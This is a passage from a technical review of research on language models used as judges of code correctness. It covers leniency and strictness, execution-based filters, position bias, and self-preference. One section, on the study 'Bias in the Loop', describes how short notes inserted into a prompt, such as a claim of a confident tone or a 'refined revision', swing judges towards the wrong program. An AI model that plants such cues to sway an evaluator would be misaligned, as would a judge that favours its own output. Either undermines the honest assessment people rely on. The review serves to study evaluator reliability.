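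A few of the apparent false rejections were right, because the function was wrong and the tests had missed it. These labeling errors remained even though Crupi and colleagues had tried to remove unreliable problems from their benchmark, CoderEval. They dropped 59 of its 460 problems because the reference solution failed its own tests, nine because an empty function passed, and 18 because a function that only returned a fixed value passed. Some of the false rejections in Jin and Chen's figures may also be defensible. MBPP usually describes a task in a single sentence, so a judge can reasonably read the task differently from the person who wrote the reference solution. Jin and Chen acknowledge this possibility, and it may be one reason Claude rejected more than twice as many correct programs on MBPP as on HumanEval.

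### Why other studies find judges too lenient

GPT-4-turbo, the best judge Crupi and colleagues tested, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions, and they conclude that it is especially poor at spotting wrong code. Moon and colleagues found that GPT-4o was also lenient, even before they added comments that made it more lenient. These results seem to contradict those of Jin and Chen, who found that judges reject too much code.

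Two of these studies tested GPT-4o. On Moon and colleagues' unedited Python programs, it accepted 84.7% of the correct ones and 36.9% of the incorrect ones. On HumanEval, with Jin and Chen's bare prompt, it accepted 73.8% of the correct programs and 2.4% of the incorrect ones. The two sets of results differ far more on incorrect programs than on correct ones.

Moon and colleagues used programs that people had submitted to a contest, believing them correct. The buggy HumanEval programs were made by planting a defect, such as a wrong operator or value, in correct solutions. Planted defects seem easier to notice, and this alone can make a judge look strict, because it shifts the midpoint from which *c* is measured. If GPT-4o had accepted 84.7% of correct programs in both studies, the fall in false acceptances from 36.9% to 2.4% would still have moved *c* from −0.34 to +0.47.

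An experiment by Crupi and colleagues supports this explanation without changing the model. They took 332 correct functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had both accepted and used a tool to plant a bug in each. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, including those in Java, where GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the wrong functions whose bugs had not been planted.

The two judges also rejected many harmless rewrites of the same 332 functions, such as a `for` loop turned into an equivalent `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half in each language. Some of these rejections may be noise, since the researchers chose functions that both judges had accepted once and report no second verdicts on the unchanged code. Still, much of GPT-3.5-turbo's success with the planted bugs comes from how often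 it rejects edited code of any kind, while GPT-4-turbo clearly distinguished the bugs from the harmless rewrites.

Planted bugs can be hard to find. On QuixBugs, with the bare prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs and Gemini accepted 22.5%. The set has only 40 problems, but these rates are far higher than on HumanEval or MBPP, perhaps because checking a classic algorithm, such as a sorting method, takes more tracing.

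It may also matter that people wrote the reference solutions, because Crupi and colleagues found that judges underrate human-written code. Results also vary by programming language. On Crupi and colleagues' functions, GPT-4-turbo was lenient with Java but strict with Python, where it rejected 54% of the correct functions and accepted 35% of the wrong ones. Calling a model a lenient or strict judge therefore means little without specifying what it judged and with which prompt. Some models are more consistent, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which rejected most correct Python programs in both Moon and colleagues' experiment and Jin and Chen's.

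### Testing the judge's own fix

Jin and Chen propose a way to catch false rejections by running the judge's corrected program. Suppose a judge rejects `common` because it supposedly fails on empty lists, and offers this fix:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    if not l1 or not l2:
        return []
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

The new lines change nothing, because the original already returns an empty list in these cases. A filter can discover this by running both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. It then decides as follows:

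- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "correct".
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the judge has broken a working program, and the filter again changes the verdict to "correct".
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and asks the judge again, up to twice, telling it which tests failed. If this settles nothing, the rejection stands.

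The filter lowered the false rejection rate, averaged over the five judges, from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Claude's rate on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, because some buggy programs passed the tests.

The gain is large, but the filter requires a machine that can run the code, a judge that supplies a fix and, most importantly, a good set of tests. Anyone who has the benchmark's tests can run them on the original program and ignore the judge. This should accept practically every reference solution, whereas GPT-4o with the filter still rejected 40% of those in MBPP. The remaining false rejections probably occur when the judge gives no usable fix or when generated tests check for something the task doesn't require. Jin and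 Chen didn't test the filter with generated tests alone, which is how a project without its own tests would have to use it.

Their general point about execution is sound, however. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 model agents all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw, even though some of them had been instructed to argue against the finding. The flaw did not exist, and a single practical test was enough to show this.

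### Do explanations help with prose and harm with code?

The usual advice is to have a judge explain its ratings. An early study, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings of text consistently brought them closer to people's ratings. Later evidence does not strongly support either the idea that explanations help judges of prose or the idea that they harm judges of code, though comparing this study with Jin and Chen's results suggests both.

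With prose, the results are mixed. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) found that asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on ratings of stories. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) had the model OLMo2-32B rate short texts, and its ratings agreed better with people's when it gave the score before the explanation. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first.

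*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) suggests why explanations can hurt accuracy. Before a model gives a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and the average score weighted by these probabilities is often a better measure than the single most likely score. After writing an explanation, the model tends to put nearly all the probability on one score, which removes information about its uncertainty. When the average was used, judges were more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. The difference was small for GPT-4o (88.0% without explanations versus 87.4% with them when scoring answers one at a time on the RewardBench benchmark) and larger for Llama 3.1 8B (79.3% versus 72.7%).

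With code, reasoning before the verdict often helps. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as pairwise judges, with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding, and it helped little or did harm on safety and knowledge questions. Crupi and colleagues found that the prompt made only a small difference. On Java, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.16 when it gave only a rating, 0.17 when it also gave an explanation, and 0.21 when it reasoned first.

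*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small judges on mathematics with both quick verdicts and long reasoning, and eight did better with quick verdicts. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but these judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare it with the student's, so reasoning had less to contribute. A judge of code without a reference solution has to work out for itself whether the code is correct.

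The order of the steps probably explains much of the conflict. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't improve it. All three of Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the request for an explanation, and sometimes a fix, made GPT-4o reject more programs before it had written either. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only after a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. The shorter request for an explanation applied to both verdicts and still made GPT-4o much stricter, so the one-sided wording can't be the whole reason. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may change the standard a judge applies rather than how well it reasons.

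Their 2025 study also tried two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict. One had the judge list what the task requires and check the program against each item. The other had it describe what the program should do and what it actually does, and compare the two. These prompts raised acceptance of correct programs over the bare prompt in 14 of 18 comparisons. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the list and 85.4% with the descriptions. Dividing a verdict into steps does not always help, however. The claim-checking method that Aly and colleagues applied to code did far worse than a direct verdict. Even when they withheld the half of the comparisons in which the method had used the same questions for both programs, it was right in only 36.9% of the rest.

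Jin and Chen tested the two analysis-first prompts only on correct programs, so the higher acceptance rates could reflect better judgment or a more lenient threshold. Running the same prompts on the buggy programs from the 2026 study would show which.

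## The order of candidates and the wording of the judging prompt

A remark in the prompt can change a judge's verdict, and so can the order of the programs when the judge compares two, even though neither affects which program works.

### Swapping two programs

To measure position bias, an experimenter shows a judge the same two programs twice, the second time in reverse order. If the programs are the faulty `common` and its corrected version, a judge that picks the first program both times has picked the correct one once and the faulty one once.

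With prose, a verdict that reverses when the candidates are swapped may be harmless. Brocai and Becker (2026, *Pair Difficulty Matters*) had six fairly small models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that the teachers ranked furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that a reversed verdict on a close pair amounts to a tie, which is a sensible answer when two texts are nearly equal in quality. They add that this matters less for tasks such as coding, when there is an objective label and the candidates clearly differ in quality.

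If exactly one program in a pair is correct, a tie is never the right answer. When a judge picks a different program after their order is swapped, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, however similar the programs look. A judge that does this on 30% of pairs therefore loses 15 percentage points of overall accuracy from those pairs alone.

Researchers report position bias either as the share of contradictions or as the gap in accuracy between the two orders, and the two can differ a lot. Here is an invented judge's record on 100 pairs:

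| Choice over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The correct program both times | 60 |
| The faulty program both times | 10 |
| Whichever program comes first | 20 |
| Whichever program comes second | 10 |

The judge picks the correct program in 80 pairs when that program comes first and in 70 when it comes second. Swapping the order changes its choice in 30 pairs, but the accuracy gap is only 10 points because the judge favors the first position in some of those pairs and the second in others, and these effects partly cancel out. The share of pairs in which the choice changes can never be smaller than the accuracy gap.

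### Order effects in code judges

On CodeJudgeBench, where one program in each pair passed the tests and the other failed, Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second candidate in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate on code generation when the correct program came first, but more accurate on code repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the least position bias. Since the direction of the bias depends on the model and sometimes on the task, a fixed correction such as "discount the first answer" wouldn't work.

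Position bias does more damage when a judge has to pick one program from several. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five attempts at each problem, counting a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on single pairs (72.9% and 72.4%), but on five attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's position bias, which is plausible because they alternated the correct program's position and one wrong choice meant failure.

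The best newer models contradict themselves much less, at least on questions with clear answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, only some of which concern code. Swapping the answers changed this share of verdicts:

| Judge | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9% |
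| GPT-5.4 | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% |

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the models' results might differ in normal use. Low rates on this benchmark don't guarantee low rates elsewhere. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory judgments on 55.6% of pairs in one set of long texts. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports strong order effects when judges predict developers' code preferences.

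### Adding notes to the prompt

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues kept the programs fixed and changed the prompt. They used CodeJudgeBench's three tasks and three judges: Qwen3-4B, a small general model; Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model; and a closed GPT model whose version they don't name. As in CodeJudgeBench's own tests, each judge had to write its own answer before judging and could not declare a tie.

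One of the twelve cues was the order of the candidates. The other eleven were short notes describing the two answers. For example, one cue described the first answer with "Communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and the second as hesitant and somewhat negative in tone. Zhao and colleagues meant every note to favour the first answer and added it whether or not that answer was correct, so the note supported the wrong choice whenever the correct program came second.

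These are the accuracies on code generation, in percent, for eight of the notes:

| Note about the first answer | Coder-3B, correct first | Coder-3B, correct second | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Qwen3-4B, correct second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0 | 44.3 | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Refined revision of a draft | 86.9 | 16.8 | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
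| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 73.8 | 31.7 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Written by "AlphaCode2" | 66.1 | 38.7 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| 90% of developers preferred its style | 58.3 | 47.2 | 61.3 | 76.0 |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 54.7 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 79.8 |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 57.6 | 80.2 |

The note about tone raised how often Coder-3B picked the first program from 58% to 92%. With the note, the model therefore appears very accurate when the correct program comes first and very inaccurate when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 50.5% with the note and 52.6% without it, both close to guessing. Qwen3-4B was more accurate, averaging 71.6% with the note and 71.5% without it, and its choice of the first program rose from 46% to 55%. Like most of the comments that Moon and colleagues added to programs, the note changed which programs the judges picked without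 making them much better or worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

Some notes had the opposite of the intended effect. Both judges picked the first answer less often when the prompt described it as extended and highly detailed. The programs stayed the same length, so this doesn't contradict the length bias found elsewhere. Perhaps the judges preferred the description of the second answer, "concise, to-the-point".

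Zhao and colleagues also looked at the probability that Coder-3B gave to its choice on two pairs. On a hard pair with the correct program first, the note about tone raised the probability of the right answer from 0.012 to 0.707. One sentence can therefore greatly change a judge's probabilities, but two pairs are too few to show how typical this change is.

### A problem with the GPT results

*Bias in the Loop* reports in its introduction that distraction, the note about formatting and trivia, lowered GPT's accuracy on test generation from 77.46% to 62.51%. But its detailed results give 60.96% for distraction and 62.51% for the note naming AlphaCode2. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct answer first, so even if the figures are accurate, higher accuracy could reflect either better judgment or a stronger preference for whichever answer comes first.

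A more serious problem is that GPT's published overall accuracy equals Qwen3-4B's plus a constant for each task, in all 36 combinations of prompt and task. The constant is 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for code repair and 19.03 for test generation. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 43.48% on test generation with the AlphaCode2 note, and adding 19.03 gives GPT's 62.51%. On the easy pairs, GPT's scores again equal Qwen3-4B's plus a constant for each task, except that they are exactly 97.50% wherever the sum would be higher.

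Separate runs of two different models would not produce this pattern. An error in preparing the results might be the cause, but unless the researchers explain the pattern, these figures are not usable evidence about GPT or closed models in general.

### Repeatable verdicts and missing verdicts

Zhao and colleagues also ran each comparison twice with the same prompt, using settings that allow some random variation. Without a note, Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict in 83.6% of code generation pairs, 91.4% of repair pairs and 70.6% of test generation pairs. Coder-3B did so in 58.6%, 65.8% and 50.4%. The note about tone raised Coder-3B's rates to 86.1%, 87.1% and 80.6%, which looks like a large gain in reliability.

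The gain comes from its preference for the first position. A judge that ignores both programs and picks the first with probability *p* will repeat its verdict with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With *p* = 0.92, Coder-3B's rate on code generation with the note, this gives 85%, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues observed. Norman and colleagues also found high consistency alongside position bias in Qwen 3 8B. Its self-agreement on JudgeBench was 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but swapping the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts.

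Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of inputs, compared with 99% for Coder-3B. On the rest, Qwen3-4B often kept writing until it ran out of room, or began solving the programming problem instead of judging the answers. The published accuracies exclude these cases. On code generation, it answered 48.9% of the time with 71.5% accuracy, so it gave the right verdict on only about 35% of all comparisons. A note may also have changed which pairs it answered, so some of the differences between its rows in the table could come from comparing different pairs.

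### When a note is fair evidence

Users also rely on the prompt to tell a judge what matters, so following it isn't always a mistake. When Shahriar and colleagues asked models to hunt for threats instead of doing a routine check, they were partly asking for more suspicious verdicts. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe two of their cues as instructions to weigh readability or performance more heavily or to prefer a certain style. But the prompts they print contain only descriptions of the answers, with no instruction to prefer either one.

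The descriptions differ in how much they should influence a sensible judge. According to the note about a refined revision, somebody edited the first answer "for clarity and correctness". If true, this is good evidence, and the judge has no obvious reason to think its user is lying. A well-known model's name or agreement with an expert handbook is weaker evidence. The popularity of a style has little bearing on whether the program works, and a note saying only that the first answer belonged to "minority groups" has none.

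The notes about tone, length, formatting and visible reasoning describe things that the judge can check in the answers, so they should give it no new information. Surprisingly, the note about tone affected Coder-3B more than the claim of correctness did. This may be because the prompt asked about the "quality" of the responses, which could include tone. A prompt asking which program passes every test would have avoided this ambiguity.

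As with comments in code, the notes should influence a judge only when it is unsure, and they did influence Qwen3-4B more when the task was harder. On code generation, the note about a refined revision raised the model's accuracy by 3 points on easy pairs and 15 on hard ones when the correct program came first, and lowered it by 2 points on easy pairs and 14 on hard ones when the correct program came second.

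All the notes are sources of bias in the statistical sense, because they accompanied right and wrong answers equally often and still shifted the verdicts. But the word "bias" can also suggest a defect in the judge, which isn't always fair. If somebody adds a false note that a program has been corrected, much of the blame lies with that person. Bias from the order of the programs is more clearly a defect in the judge, since nothing in the prompt suggests that position matters.

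This also explains why small open judges can't substitute for the best current models. Coder-3B could barely tell the programs apart, so little besides the notes and the order could influence its choice, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 82% of the same code generation pairs. Small models are also more sensitive to order on general questions. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a later version of Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts on 44.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so on 25.3%. The notes would probably affect a frontier model less, but the size of the effect needs measuring, because Norman and colleagues tested the newer models' response to order, not to notes.

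### What judging both orders can repair

A common remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does this for written answers and records contradictions as ties. For the invented judge above, the rule gives 60 correct verdicts, 10 wrong verdicts and 30 ties. Excluding ties, the judge is right 86% of the time (60 out of 70), compared with an average of 75% when it sees each pair in only one order.

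Breaking the 30 ties by coin toss would get 15 of them right and bring accuracy back to 75%. The second judgment is useful because it identifies pairs that need a better check. Running good tests on those 30 would bring the number of correct results to 90. The 10 pairs on which the judge chose the faulty program both times would still be wrong, and its verdicts alone would not distinguish them from the 60 it got right.

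Judging both orders helps more when comparing two coding models over many problems, because any advantage from being shown first then benefits both models equally. On general pairwise judging tasks, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured an average advantage of 8.6 points for the first place, and as much as 25 points for one system. Judging more problems with the models in the same order wouldn't remove this advantage, because it is consistent rather than random.

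The same idea works when a judge scores the difference between two candidates. Suppose it puts program A ahead by 3 points when A comes first, but by 1 point when B comes first. The average, 2, estimates A's real lead, and the 1-point gap between that average and each score is the effect of going first. *AgentLens* (2026) used this calculation to check its reviews of coding agents. When it compared an agent running Claude Opus with one running Claude Haiku, swapping the order did not change which agent led on any of its five measures.

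Swapping the programs can also fail to reveal the effect of a misleading note. Zhao and colleagues attached their notes to the first position, so a swap moved each note to the other program and exposed its effect. In ordinary use, a note usually moves with its program. If the faulty `common` carries the label "refined revision" and the judge trusts the label, it will choose the faulty program in both orders, so the two verdicts will agree despite the bias. Finding this bias would require removing the label and judging again, or running both functions on two copies of the list 6, 8, 1 to see which returns the numbers in sorted order.

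## Which model or person wrote the code

A judge can favour a program because of who wrote it, even when the prompt doesn't name the author. Each model has its own habits in naming variables, laying out code and writing comments, and a judge may favour code that resembles its own without identifying itself as the author.

### Why self-preference is hard to establish in prose

A judge that prefers its own answer to a rival's may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the score a judge gives an answer as the answer's quality plus the judge's bias towards it. A win rate reflects only the sum of the two, so it can't be used alone to measure bias.

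In one of the team's comparisons, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B answered the same general instructions, and each then judged both sets of answers. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. A panel of three other models gave them 54.5%. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself, although comparing only the two judges would suggest mild self-preference in at least one of them. The team measures bias by subtracting the panel's figure from the judge's own, so the result depends on the panel's accuracy. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test items. None of the team's three datasets is a code benchmark.

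With code, a test suite can replace the panel. The judge is right to prefer its own program if that program passes and the rival's fails. If the results are reversed, preferring its own is an error that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) call harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*

### When the judge's own program is wrong

Chen and colleagues tested 11 judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The code tasks came from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. The other tasks were competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions about facts. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. If the verdicts from the two orders contradicted each other, that also counted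 as a tie.

Models that wrote better programs were also better judges of code, with a correlation of 0.90. When the strongest judges preferred their own programs, they were usually right. In pairs with exactly one correct program, Qwen2.5 72B was right 85% of the time when it chose its own, and Llama 3.3 70B 81%.

The table shows how often some of the judges chose their own answer when it was wrong and the other was right, in percent.

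| Judge | Code | Mathematics | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.4 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.6 | 39.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 34.3 | 73.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.6 | 63.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.6 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.7 | 86.2 | 73.5 |

More capable models tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference on mathematics and facts. The trend was weaker on code, where Llama 3.3 70B had about the same rate as the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Strong models make fewer mistakes, so their high rates are based on fewer cases, and probably on harder problems.

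Harmful self-preference can occur only on problems that the judge itself got wrong, which makes the rates difficult to interpret. A model that wrongly treats Python sets as ordered might write the faulty function `common` and then approve it as a judge. But it would approve the same function from any other author, so the approval comes from its mistake about sets rather than from favouritism towards its own code.

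Separating the two requires knowing how often the same judge, on the same problems, prefers a *third* model's wrong program to a correct one. Chen and colleagues don't report this. They compare the harmful rates with how often each judge preferred its own answer overall, which was always below 40% on code. But the overall figure includes pairs where both programs are right or both are wrong, and a tie is a sensible verdict on those pairs. Guessing would give a harmful rate of at most 50%, and six of the 11 judges were below that on code.

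The published figures are also inconsistent for at least one judge. For Llama 3.1 8B compared with Phi-3.5, the paper's two self-preference measures imply that the judge was right on at most 24% of pairs with one correct program, but the paper reports an accuracy of 53.0%. The measures may treat ties differently. Small differences between judges mean little until this mismatch is explained.

### What reasoning before the verdict changes

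The judges in those tests answered with a single letter. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of them, letting each reason step by step before its verdict. They also tested five DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are models of similar size and origin that learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's output. These are the rates of harmful self-preference on code, in percent:

| Judge | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning (distilled model) |
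|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.6 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |

The first two columns can be compared more directly because the same model judges the same programs in both. In the last column, different models judge their own mistakes, which are also different. Those models may also have declared more ties, which would lower the harmful rate without making them any better at finding the correct program.

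Reasoning helped less with facts, where the distilled models still had rates of 33% to 62%. This makes sense, because a judge can find a bug by working through the program but can't work out a fact it never learned. Long reasoning also doesn't reliably remove self-preference when models judge general answers. *Beyond the Surface* reports that the distilled Qwen 32B model overstated its own win rate by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B.

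### The bias coefficient

Crupi and colleagues measured favouritism in pointwise judging. For each judge and each author, they took the average of the verdict minus the gold label, counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. Suppose a judge assesses four programs by one author:

| Program | Gold label | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +1 |
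| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, so the bias coefficient is 1/4, or +0.25, which means the judge overrates this author. The coefficient measures the direction of the errors, not how many there are. If the judge had also rejected program B, the differences would be 0, −1, +1 and 0, and the coefficient would be zero even though half the verdicts were wrong.

Crupi and colleagues found that seven of the eight judges didn't overrate their own code significantly more than other models' code. The exception was GPT-4-turbo, whose coefficient on Java was +0.41 for its own functions and averaged +0.26 for those of the other seven models. This difference was statistically significant but negligible in size.

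The extra 0.15 appears only when GPT-4-turbo judges its own functions. In the published coefficients, the four other judges that Crupi and colleagues consider reasonably reliable averaged +0.29 for GPT-4-turbo's functions, the same as for everyone else's. If GPT-4-turbo's mistakes were just harder to spot, those judges should have overrated its functions more than other functions. This is better evidence of self-preference than a high win rate, though the four judges are weaker and may have missed subtleties that would fool GPT-4-turbo regardless of who wrote the code. GPT-4-turbo's next highest coefficient, +0.35, was for functions by GPT-3.5-turbo, a related model.

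### Do judges underrate code that people wrote?

Every judge had a negative coefficient for human-written functions. On Java, GPT-4-turbo's was −0.47 and GPT-3.5-turbo's was −0.72. The average was −0.37 for all eight judges and −0.45 for the five best (the paper's table swaps these two labels). The coefficients for model-written functions were all zero or higher.

Part of this contrast is built into the measure. Let *p* be the share of an author's programs that are correct. With *H* and *F* again standing for the shares of correct and incorrect programs that the judge accepts, the coefficient is

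(1 − *p*) × *F* − *p* × (1 − *H*)

The first term comes from false acceptances and the second from false rejections. The human functions were reference solutions that had passed the tests, so *p* = 1 and the first term disappears. Even a judge that ignored style would have a negative coefficient for human code if it ever rejected a correct program. It could easily have a positive coefficient for a model whose programs often failed.

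A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of −0.47 means that it accepted 53% of the correct human-written Java functions. The paper doesn't give the matching figure for model-written functions, but it can be estimated at about 80% from the coefficients and the judge's overall error rates. So the gap is probably real for this judge, though smaller than it looks from the coefficients.

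Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code seems less "natural" to a language model than code written by itself or another model. This is plausible. In prose, when *Beyond the Surface* had another model rewrite both candidates' answers in the same style, the excess in the win rate that the untuned Llama 3.1 8B gave itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Crupi and colleagues didn't run a similar test for code, which would have a model rewrite the human functions without changing their behaviour and then check whether judges accept more of them.

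Missing context could also explain the gap, since a function may call helpers that the judge can't see. To test this, Crupi and colleagues repeated their analyses on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems without outside dependencies. The judges were no more effective on these problems, and GPT-4-turbo was still the best. But for this check the researchers reported only on overall accuracy, so it's unclear whether the gap between human and model code shrank.

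Problem difficulty may matter even more. The human functions cover all 184 Java problems in the study, but the models' correct functions cover only the problems the models could solve. If harder problems need longer or stranger code, a judge would reject more of the human functions regardless of who wrote them. Comparing human and model solutions that pass the tests for the same problems would remove most of this difference. Without that comparison, the results show that judges often reject correct human code, but not that they reject it because a person wrote it.

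### Accuracy by authoring model

On CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the candidates. The table below shows accuracy, in percent, on code generation when the judges saw the code with its comments. Each column is for one model that wrote candidates.

| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
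| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9 | 82.8 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1 | 69.7 | 86.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3 | 66.2 | 73.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 57.0 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| Average of 12 judges | 62.1 | 69.3 | 79.5 |

Almost every judge did best on Claude's programs and worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The difference was larger when the judge had to find the correct programs among five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 81.9% of Claude's sets of five but only 42.5% of its own.

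None of this can be favouritism towards an author, because both programs in a pair come from the same model. A preference for Gemini's style, for example, would apply to both programs.

The more likely cause is that the three models make different mistakes on different problems. A strong model solves the easy problems every time, which leaves no failed program to pair with a correct one, so its pairs come mostly from harder problems, where its errors are probably subtler. The benchmark classifies 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs as hard, compared with 22% of Claude's. These figures can't confirm the explanation, though, because the benchmark classifies a pair as hard when few of the top judges chose correctly.

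A judge could still be unusually bad at spotting the kind of errors it makes itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no sign of this, since it scored 17.6 points lower on pairs of programs it wrote than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the average gap was 17.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 6 points below the average judge on its own pairs and only 1 point below on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This might mean it has trouble with its own errors, but RM-R1-32B, which wrote none of the programs, shows a similar pattern.

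Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges on each author's programs and found that the ranking changed from author to author. They suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the verdicts, but judges may also differ in which bugs they are good at finding. A better test of favouritism would pair a correct program by Claude with an incorrect one by Gemini, and then the reverse, ideally with matched problems and bugs. A judge that favoured Claude would do better on the first kind of pair than on the second, and the gap would be larger than for other judges.

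### A newer way to measure self-preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences by comparing only answers that were about equally good. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give answers from 20 other models scores out of ten, and paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against the ones paired with them. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer whichever order the two were shown in, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

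LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, so it favoured other models' answers. The models were split fairly evenly between favouring their own answers and favouring those of other models, so it isn't safe to assume that a judge will favour its own.

We can learn almost nothing about code from these results, because only three of the 100 prompts asked for it. Yang and colleagues considered that too few to include in their analysis by type of task.

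The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, though that is its purpose. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline equals half the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first. If LongCat favors long answers and also writes them, the method will count this as self-preference.

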